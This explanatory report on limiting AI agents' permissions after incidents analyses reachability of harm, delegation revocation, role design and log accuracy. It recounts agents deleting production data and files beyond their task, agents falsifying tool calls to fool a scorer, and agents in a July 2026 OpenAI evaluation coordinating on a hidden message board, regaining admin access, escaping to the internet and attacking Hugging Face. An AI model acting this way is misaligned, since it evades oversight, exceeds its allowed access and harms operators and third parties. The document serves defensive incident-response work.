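The calculation of R(P) starts with the remaining permissions and adds whatever they make possible, alone or in combination, then repeats with the enlarged set until nothing new appears. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that one such calculation is enough to decide whether an agent can reach a given goal, and proves that capabilities which are safe separately can be unsafe together.

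A simplified version of the PocketOS case shows how this happens. Suppose an agent has three permissions: it can use a deletion tool, read project files and send requests to the hosting company. The only harmful outcome is the loss of the production volume, and there are three facts about the system:

- The deletion tool can delete the volume.
- One of the project files contains a token.
- Anyone who has the token and can send requests to the hosting company can delete the volume.

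A responder removes the deletion tool, so P now contains only reading files and sending requests. Neither permission alone lets the agent delete anything, but the agent can read the token from a file and use it in a request that deletes the volume. R(P) still contains the harmful outcome, so the restriction has failed.

Blocking access to the file would stop the agent from getting the token, unless a copy exists somewhere else. If an earlier agent had pasted the token into a shared notebook that this agent can read, the volume would still be at risk. Revoking the token works better because every copy stops working at once.

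*Safety is Non-Compositional* calls the smallest dangerous combinations minimal unsafe sets. Before the restriction, the notebook example has three: the deletion tool alone, files plus requests, and notebook plus requests. Responders have to break all three, which they could do by removing the deletion tool and the ability to send requests, or by removing the deletion tool and revoking the token. The second option leaves the agent able to do more of its work.

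Agents that each pass the test alone can be unsafe together, for example when one can read the files and another can send requests. A group is unsafe if its members' combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, so if agents can exchange information, responders have to test them together.

The calculation is only as accurate as the list of facts it uses. Nobody at PocketOS would have listed the domain token's ability to delete volumes, because nobody there knew about it. A restriction that passes the test has therefore closed the known routes, but an undiscovered flaw may leave another open. Responders also need to include anything the agent has already started, since a queued order can cause harm even if P is empty.

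Responders can also pass the test by making an outcome less harmful. Railway's 48-hour delay still let the agent delete data but made the deletion reversible. If H contains only permanent loss, the delay removes permanent loss from R(P), as long as someone notices the deletion in that time.

### Authority passed between agents

When several agents share work, an agent may receive the same authority from more than one source. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent this as a graph G, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first has delegated authority to the second. At the top are roots, which other systems trust from the start. Reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace a path back to a root. If someone withdraws a delegation e, the agents that should lose their authority are:

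reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

In words, these are the agents that had a path before the change and have none after it.

Suppose agents A and B both delegate to agent C, which delegates to D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D still have authority through B, so neither should lose it. Many systems would get this wrong; for example, one that removes everything below the withdrawn delegation would cut off both C and D. A system can also remove too little. If C's authority comes only from A, and D belongs to another organisation, a system that tracks only its own agents would cut off C but leave D with its authority.

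Even a carefully designed system can fail to revoke authority when two delegations are withdrawn at once. If A and B both withdraw their delegations to C, then C and D should lose their authority. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately will count the other delegation as still valid each time, and will revoke nothing.

Shared agents occur in ordinary software. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one source, and in eight the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. Across the 500 runs, removing everything below a withdrawn delegation would have cut off shared agents that still had a valid source in 320 cases. These were test workflows, so the figures don't measure how often the problem arises at companies.

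After an incident, however, the formula may protect the wrong agent. If C misused its tools, withdrawing A's delegation won't stop it, because C still has authority from B. Responders need to revoke all of C's authority, whatever its source, which Liu and colleagues consider appropriate when someone has compromised a key. This may interrupt legitimate work for B, but in the first hour that will usually do less harm than overlooking one of C's sources of authority. The formula is more useful later, for removing one delegation without disturbing the agents that still need to work. It also assumes that one valid source is enough, so it doesn't fit systems that require two approvals.

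If responders let C continue for B, they have to separate C's work for B from its work for A. Otherwise, jobs that C began under A's authority could finish under B's. Zhu and Wang would let C continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to permissions that don't depend on A.

### The Amazon Kiro outage

People can also give an agent more authority than it needs. In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) of the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, reporting that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the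 second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon disputed the cause in its public reply, blaming a misconfigured role and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon had also told Rosner-Uddin that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

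The two versions mostly agree on the events. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that Kiro exceeded the engineer's permissions. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether to blame the permissions or the agent's choice, and the outage wouldn't have happened without both. An engineer with the same access might well have chosen a less drastic repair. But the company can correct a role's permissions more reliably than an agent's judgement.

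Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. In peer review, a second person checks a request before it takes effect, whether it comes from an engineer or an agent. In its reply, Amazon doesn't mention giving Kiro narrower permissions than the engineer who runs it, which would have addressed the employees' complaint more directly.

The number of incidents is also disputed. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that an AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

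Another argument followed in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026), citing other outlets, reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon denied having introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. If so, removing the tool's permissions would not have prevented that incident, because it was the engineer who acted on the advice.

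### Limits the agent cannot change

PocketOS had written rules for its agent. One was never to guess. Another prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The git rule didn't mention storage volumes, though its purpose was clear enough. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. According to ServiceNow's article, an explanation given afterward may have nothing to do with what caused the action.

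An instruction in the model's input can make some actions less likely, but it takes a limit outside the model to check the resulting tool call. That limit applies the same rule however the model arrived at the call. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to treat built-in guardrails as helpful but insufficient. Crane drew a similar conclusion from the deletion, arguing that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive requests.

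The limit works only if the agent can't alter it. If the allowlist is in a file that the agent can edit, then R(P) includes every destination the agent could add. R(P) also includes anything the agent could reach by issuing itself a new token or restarting the harness with different settings. Dehghantanha counts sandboxes, the programs that validate tool calls, secret storage and the systems that issue credentials among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. A responder who narrows an agent's role should check that the agent can't compromise any of these components.

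Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, describes a setup in which the agent runs in a small virtual machine and all its traffic leaves through a proxy, a program outside the machine that forwards requests. The proxy holds the credentials and adds them to permitted requests. The agent can use the credentials without receiving them, so it can't copy them into a shared note. The proxy also records the connections it refuses, so responders can see what the agent tried to reach.

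Such a proxy still depends on how precisely its rules distinguish requests. Railway's API accepted domain changes and volume deletions at the same web address, so a rule that allowed the address would have allowed both. To allow one without the other, the proxy would have had to inspect each request's contents, or the token would have needed fewer permissions.

The service that carries out an action is often the best place to limit it, because every route to the action passes through that service. However, someone else often controls the service. PocketOS could have deleted the token or kept it away from the agent, but only Railway could make its API wait 48 hours before deleting a volume.

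## Working out the role the agent should be limited to

In the first hours, responders remove whichever permissions they can remove quickly, so the ones left may have little to do with the agent's job. An agent that processes invoices might have lost the email tool it needs but still be able to change suppliers' bank details, which isn't part of its job. Before the agent goes back to regular work, someone has to decide what it should be able to do and write this down as a role with clear limits.

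The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the agent's purpose.
2. List the operations that the purpose requires.
3. Rebuild from logs what the agent actually did.
4. Compare the two lists and decide what to do about each difference.
5. Write the role.
6. Test it on past tasks.
7. Enforce it outside the model.

The third step is the easiest to automate because the logs already exist and a program can turn them into a list of permissions in minutes. But a role copied from the logs can include permissions the agent shouldn't have and also leave out ones it needs.

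### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent can perform 40 operations across the accounting system, email and file storage. One day the account number on an invoice doesn't match the company's records, and the agent changes the records so that the payment can go through. Staff take the agent offline and start working out a smaller role for it.

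The finance team states that the agent's purpose is to match invoices to orders, prepare payments for approval and report the tax. From this they list ten operations the agent needs. They then check 60 days of logs and find that the agent used 12. One of these is looking up exchange rates, which the team had forgotten. The agent needs it for foreign invoices, so the list grows to 11.

| | Needed | Not needed |
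|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 10 | 2 |
| Not in the logs | 1 | 27 |

The two unwanted operations in the logs are changing bank details and creating new suppliers. The agent also needs to send the quarterly tax summary, but this isn't in the logs because the 60 days fell between two quarter-ends.

A role copied from the logs would keep all 12 operations the agent had used, so the agent could change bank details again, and it would fail to send the next tax summary. A role based on both the agent's purpose and the logs keeps 11 operations and removes 29.

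### From a purpose to a list of operations

A purpose such as "tidy this folder" leaves the agent to work out what it may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents were casually asked to clean up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project and the fifth was an old backup of credentials. The request covered only the rubbish, but three agents also deleted the backup. A role that allowed "delete files" would have permitted this, so the role has to specify which files each operation applies to.

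*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

- **Tools:** The agent can see the payment tool but not the tool for editing suppliers.
- **Steps:** It can prepare a payment only after matching the invoice to an order.
- **Arguments:** It can pay only the account on record, up to a fixed sum.
- **Data:** A supplier search returns names and payment terms but hides tax numbers.
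- **Delegation:** A sub-agent that reads scanned invoices cannot prepare payments.

Agent software often supports only some of these levels. In an audit reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), all three agent frameworks examined controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the values in each call by default. Outside services can also limit users to broad permissions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) points out that a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar, including permission to change existing events.

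Tool names can also mislead whoever writes the list. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for services to offer them. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions fully cover what the tools do. The finance team should therefore try out an unfamiliar tool, or read its code, before adding it.

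Even an accurate list of operations may not settle which permissions to grant, because services bundle operations together. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, treats a task T as a set of operations and writes A(F) for everything that a grant of permissions F allows. The grant is sufficient if it covers the task:

T ⊆ A(F)

A grant that is enough for a task is minimal if no other such grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal grants. For example, an agent that has to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, could use either of two permissions. One covers 286 methods in 10 services and includes the power to change data. The other covers 565 methods in 27 services, but it can do less damage because it is read-only.

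Xu checked Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables for tasks with no single smallest grant. These made up between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the figures don't show how often agents run into the problem in practice.

Leaving the choice to a model is risky. In 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, six frontier models picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. After an incident, that person can choose based on what the agent did. If it altered data, the read-only permission is probably safer despite its breadth, but if it leaked data, the narrower permission may be better.

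A language model can also draft the list. In *Sapien* (2026), a model reads the task prompt and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task before the agent starts. A separate program then checks every tool call against the policy. Because the model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside material, a malicious web page can't influence the policy, though a badly worded or manipulated prompt still can.

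A policy for each task can be tighter than a role. The invoice agent, for example, needs to send a tax summary on only four days a year. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. The agent may still find another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### What past use can show

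Companies have long had the same problem with their employees' permissions. One approach, role mining, works out roles from the permissions people already hold. In *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012), an algorithm takes a record of which users have which permissions and looks for a set of roles that explains it. If 20 accountants hold the same nine permissions, it may propose an "accountant" role containing those nine.

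The algorithm can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception without other information. It can list the exceptions for an expert to check, which is much less work than checking every permission. Hybrid role mining adds information about the business. The finance team's comparison does this on a small scale, using the agent's purpose to supply information missing from the record.

Other programs, known as policy miners, infer access rules from logs of what people did. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) presents a general method for building them. In most tests, the resulting rules allowed at least 80% of the requests they should have allowed. They did worse with one type of policy, for which the logs contained barely 7% of all possible requests. The paper concludes that policy miners should help human administrators rather than replace them.

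Past use is still a good guide to which permissions an agent can lose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Cloud providers offer tools that suggest removing whatever permissions an account has not used. In the invoice example, this advice would have been right for 27 of the 28 unused operations. The tools would not have suggested removing the permission to change bank details, because the agent had used it.

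*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns access rules from agents' own records. During a trial period in which users make only valid requests, the system records the order in which the agent calls its tools. It also groups similar inputs, writes a pattern for each group and sets limits on conditions such as the time of day. In one example, a research agent may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25.

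The researchers tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the system learned the rules from 60 valid requests, and the researchers then tested those rules on 40 valid and 10 misleading requests. In total, the system accepted two of the 20 misleading requests and rejected eight of the 80 valid ones. Half of the wrongly rejected requests had unusually long inputs or processing times. The other half departed from the workflows the system had recorded, as a request for a quarterly tax summary would.

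Someone should read such rules before using them. Abaev and colleagues say that the pattern in their example limits the agent to text files in two folders, but its last part matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders.

A larger problem after an incident is that the system is designed for a trial period in which nothing went wrong. The researchers suggest leaving out rare inputs, by setting a minimum frequency or having staff review them. A minimum frequency could make matters worse. OpenAI's agents used the package store as a message board so often that the messages would have passed any reasonable threshold, while a legitimate task that occurs four times a year might fall below it.

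Operators can instead create a new record of the agent's tool use. *RATION* (2026) permits every tool an agent uses in runs without an attack. If no suitable runs exist, a language model writes artificial requests, a program checks them, and the agent carries them out. This works well against outside attackers. But an agent that misuses its tools without any attacker may do so in the new runs too, and a single use would be enough to get the tool permitted.

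*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records where each value in a tool call came from and learns which patterns are normal. This could help when an ordinary operation uses a value from an unusual source. For example, the invoice agent might prepare a payment to an account number that came from an email instead of the supplier records.

### Whether the logs are accurate

All these methods assume that the logs match what the agent did. The best evidence on this comes from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that at least 96 of them (about 7%) contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from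 the one that had run.

All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents aimed to fool the automated scorer of their cybersecurity test, and the investigators saw no case in which an agent planned to deceive people this way. METR could not rule out subtler falsification, but thought that if it existed, there would probably also have been cases between the crude tests and a perfect deception.

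OpenAI found that tampering did not affect its graders' and monitors' logs. This seems to conflict with METR's account, because the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained the altered outputs. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or it may mean that no agent edited a log after the event. METR found no successful case of such editing either. An unedited log can still contain a false result if a compromised tool produced it. METR published without seeing OpenAI's report, so neither document resolves the difference.

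Missing records were more common than false ones. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had produced each one.

The finance team could do the same by taking 100 changes from the accounting system's records and looking for each in the agent's logs. If ten were missing, the logs would cover roughly 90% of the agent's changes. This works only if the agent can't alter the accounting system's records. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that a clean review means little unless the organisation can show that its records are complete. Anthropic's first review of its own incidents missed one because the review had left out some sessions.

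Using AI to read the logs introduces further errors. The OpenAI transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. Another described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect they missed other mistakes.

False or missing records affect the role less if the people defining it start from the agent's purpose. If the invoice agent had hidden its changes to bank details, the finance team would still have left that operation out of the role, because the job doesn't require it. But they might not have known that they had bank details to correct.

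### Testing the role on past tasks

The quickest way to test the new role is to check it against past tool calls, without running the agent. The role should allow the calls that were part of legitimate work and refuse the ones that caused the incident. The calls have to go back far enough to cover rare tasks. For the invoice agent, that means at least one quarter-end.

Running the agent again with fewer permissions shows whether it can still complete its work. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a coding agent needs the permissions that a project's instructions request. It removes one permission at a time, runs the task in a sandbox with the rest, and checks the result with functional tests. If the result passes both with and without the permission, the task doesn't need it.

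Removing permissions one at a time to see which are needed can mislead the team if two permissions do the same job. Suppose an invoice agent can send a tax summary by email or through a website. Removing either permission alone would cause no failure, so both would look unnecessary, but removing both would stop the agent from sending the summary. The team therefore has to test the finished role as a whole.

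*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a way to work out what role a coding agent should be limited to. Its framework can leave network access, file access and system privileges open, restrict them or lock them down. It then compares the agent's success and costs with those of an unrestricted agent on the same tasks.

A test should also count the legitimate actions that the role blocks, because otherwise a role that allowed nothing would score best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks prevented.

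### Turning an incident into a rule

Responders can ban the behaviour that caused the incident instead of working out a whole role. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates this for AI agents. A developer first writes incident rules, each of which names a tool, describes a harmful result in ordinary language and specifies how to repair it. After using that tool, the agent checks whether the harmful result has occurred. If it has, the agent makes the repair, stops its task and writes a new rule to prevent a similar incident.

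In one example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Following the incident rule, it deletes the copy and looks for other exposed files. It then writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The system checks later plans against this rule before the agent acts.

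The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on a coding agent, an agent that does household tasks in a simulation and a web-browsing agent. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks and judged the results by hand. AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents with the coding agent, all 143 with the household agent and 44 of 47 with the browser agent.

Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times to test whether the new rules prevented further incidents. The agents had no preventive rules in the first round, and could add or improve rules after each incident.

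| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents with the coding agent, so each must have covered several tasks. But the agents repeated the same tasks in each round, which makes prevention easier than with new ones. AIR did not flag any of 85 safe tasks as an incident, although the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons. The test did not measure how often the new preventive rules would block legitimate plans.

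The researchers also tested incident rules written by GPT-5 instead of by developers, as in the main tests. Detection remained above 80% for every kind of agent, but some rules were too narrow or too vague. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects, while one saying that a microwave may cause a fire could block ordinary cooking. Some proposed repairs were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. The researchers recommend that people check and correct the rules.

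AIR's rules prohibit particular plans and allow everything else, unlike a bounded role. After the invoice incident, AIR might produce a rule against changing bank details, but the agent could still create a new supplier with the new account number. AIR also relies on the agent's own reasoning to detect incidents and carry out repairs, so it is better suited to careless mistakes than to deliberate attempts to get around restrictions.

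### A signed scope manifest

Raftari proposes writing the role as a signed scope manifest, a file that software can read and enforce. Each run of an agent would have its own manifest, listing:

- the systems it may act on
- the destinations it may not contact
- the kinds of data it may use
- the actions it may take
- the time at which its authorisation expires.

A digital signature lets the harness detect any later change to the file, including one by the agent. Before every action, a program outside the model applies four tests. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for an action a is:

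Allow(a) = [a is permitted] × [its target is permitted] × [its risk is below the limit] × [the authorisation is valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the action goes ahead only if all four are true. If the invoice agent tries to prepare a small payment to a known supplier the day after its authorisation expires, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the program blocks the action.

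The third test is the hardest to apply, because someone has to choose how to measure risk and where to set the limit. The other three need only lists and a clock, except that the program must also check the arguments of any tool that can change both a supplier's address and its bank details.

The manifest also requires the harness to give the agent acceptable ways to stop. The agent could report an obstacle, decline the task, ask for a review or end the run. Repeated failure would trigger a review automatically, as would any doubt about whether a target was real or simulated. With these options, the invoice agent could have asked a person to look at the wrong account number it found.

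Raftari has not tested the proposal. One of the paper's hypotheses is that enforcing scope with software will lead to fewer unauthorised external actions than written instructions alone. The paper proposes an experiment to compare the two and measure how many tasks the agents complete.

### The role as a written instruction

The agent still needs a written version of its role, because it can't see the rules in a firewall or a credential. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

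The second sentence makes a claim about the environment that may be false. In Anthropic's own incidents, the prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the agent discovers a connection. The advice is sensible, though it rests on a preliminary investigation rather than a comparison of the two wordings.

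Anthropic also wants testers to give the written role to the program or model that watches each run, so that the monitor can alert a person and end the run if the agent goes beyond that role.

Agents don't always follow clear instructions. In OpenAI's July tests, the agents were told to use only one specified vulnerability in each target and warned that any other approach would fail. According to METR, the agents discussed this limit at length and went to great effort to get around it. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway.

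A different setup might have reduced the number that did so. After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model has a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request). OpenAI's prompts for testing research models were shorter and more generic.

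The effect is large, but the results are preliminary and OpenAI gives no rates for the two setups. Its report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the wording alone.

A hundredfold reduction can still leave too many attempts. If 10% of agents tried to compromise infrastructure with the research setup, 0.1% would do so with the production one. Among 10,000 agents, the number trying would fall from 1,000 to 10. Even ten could be enough to cause a serious incident, since in July a single agent started the main message board that about 1,200 eventually used.

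Training has the same limitation. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained agents to use no more authority than a task needs. They found this useful as an extra layer of control, but concluded that it does not replace permission checks and sandboxes. The invoice agent's prompt should include an instruction not to change bank details, and its account should not have permission to change them.

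## The July 2026 OpenAI case: a restriction that failed and the one that followed

In early July 2026, OpenAI restricted what its research agents could do with a shared service and then restarted their work. Agents were back on the internet within two days. After they broke into another company, OpenAI stopped the work and removed the service. Similar agents did the same kind of task before and after the first restriction, so the case is close to an unplanned test of narrowing permissions.

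The shared service was the package store, OpenAI's own copy of a program called Artifactory. Agents used it to install software without contacting public sites, and the store had its own internet connection to fetch the packages they requested. The agents were permitted to do little more than install software, but anything they could get the store to do for them was also within their reach.

### Warnings in May and June

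On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to make the store fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent in another run deliberately left a note there, asking any agent that found a certain protein database file to upload it. The next day, an agent in the same experiment looked for that file on Hugging Face. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using the store as a message board.

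On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet through it, relying partly on information from the board. At about the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also noticed cases of unauthorized internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit weaknesses in software, gained more control of the store by using another flaw to turn their shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts that would outlast any single run. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a program scanning OpenAI's research network for ways to connect. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network.

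They had therefore found the two things that agents would rely on in July. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI reports no new restriction on the agents until the following week. OpenAI hasn't explained the advice, but agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so staff may have thought the scanning was part of the test. Two days later, agents ran their own code inside the store for the first time.

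Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both the May sighting and the June alert among the warning signs. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day, it writes that they should have.

### The first containment

The agents eventually overloaded the store, which stopped working late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A newly built store was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

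OpenAI also placed three restrictions on how agents could use the new store:

- It removed the shared credential from new research workloads.
- It blocked the paths that agents had used to become administrators.
- It limited the types of requests that agents could send.

This narrowed the agents' permissions by removing ones they had misused while still letting them install packages, which they needed for their work. OpenAI also told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw behind the administrator access.

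The restrictions seemed to hold at first. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. OpenAI doesn't say who made them. Its cybersecurity evaluations had not yet restarted, so the attempts may have come from agents doing other work, or from staff checking the block. If they came from agents, OpenAI had evidence before the restart that agents were still trying to get outside access, though the company may not have noticed it at the time.

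OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI says it had tested the environment the agents ran in, but does not say whether it repeated those tests after rebuilding the store.

### What the agents did after the restart

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, except the start of the evaluation runs, which comes from METR's investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt store comes online |
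| 7 July, about 21:00 | The earliest runs in METR's data begin |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the store |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents write to a new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal settings |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
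| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents regain administrator access to the store |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flags unusual activity linked to the store |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

Agents regained internet access 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt store came online. That figure overstates how well the restriction worked, because the cybersecurity agents were not running for most of that time. They regained access about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data started. Those data cover only agents that later used the message board, so others may have started earlier on 7 July. Even if they did, the restriction held for no more than about a day of actual use.

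The sources give different start times for the new board. OpenAI dates the first write to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. Both may be right, because METR found that the agent behind the main board had discovered how to create folders in the store about seven hours before it used their names to ask other agents for help. The write at 16:01 may have been one of its early experiments. METR also found a smaller board that other agents had started at about 17:00.

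From then on, the agents pooled their work. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, one agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

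METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so even if there were only 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

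The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as trying to obtain the solutions to their test. METR found that the agents could generate the correct answers within hours of starting the board. They believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

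OpenAI's restrictions did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

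### Why the first restriction failed

The first restriction partly worked. The table lists each measure with what OpenAI reports happened afterwards. The last column is an inference from those events.

| Measure | What happened next | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild of the store | The old notes disappeared, but agents had a new board on 8 July | Agents could still create things in the store that other agents could see |
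| Removal of the shared credential | Agents set up the new board without logging in | The store accepted some changes from any program that could reach it |
| Block on the known route to administrator access | Attempts to become administrator failed until 13 July, when agents used a different flaw | The block worked, but only on the route it covered |
| Limits on request types | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but agents succeeded on 8 July | The limits stopped some requests but not the ones that agents used next |

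The agents went without administrator access for just over a week. This was of little use because administrator access wasn't the main danger. The agents needed only ordinary access to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they had done both in May, a month before any of them became an administrator.

#### A shared service within reach

The restriction closed the routes that responders knew about but left the store in place. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI removed several permissions from P, but R(P) still included the internet, because the agents could reach the store and the store could reach the internet. Each new flaw in the store's software could reconnect the agents to the internet. OpenAI now largely agrees, writing that its ban on direct internet access was not enough while agents could reach and exploit shared services.

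Responders could have assumed that there would be another flaw, although they could not have blocked the new one specifically because neither they nor JFrog knew about it. Agents had already found at least two flaws in the same program within five weeks, and OpenAI was about to restart a test designed to measure how well agents could find more.

The number of agents made a new discovery much more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A single agent will almost certainly fail. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

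1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

The numbers are invented, and the real agents did not work independently for long. Once they had a board, an agent that found a way out could tell the others, so only one agent had to find it.

#### A model trained during the earlier activity

Rebuilding the store deleted the agents' notes but did not change the model. The agents that set up the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained in the weeks when agents were using the old board and reaching the internet through the store. In some training runs, agents had earned rewards after misusing their environment, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI believes this training probably made it easier for agents to think of using the store as a message board.

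This is a problem that responders to an ordinary break-in don't have. They can wipe a machine and expect the intruder's tools to be gone. Here, the model could carry the habit of looking for shared storage into a clean environment, without needing any file from the old one. How much the training contributed remains uncertain. Other models have improvised message boards too, and an agent that could not finish its task had a reason to look for help whatever its training. (ExploitGym contained many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.)

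#### Responders who did not know about the board

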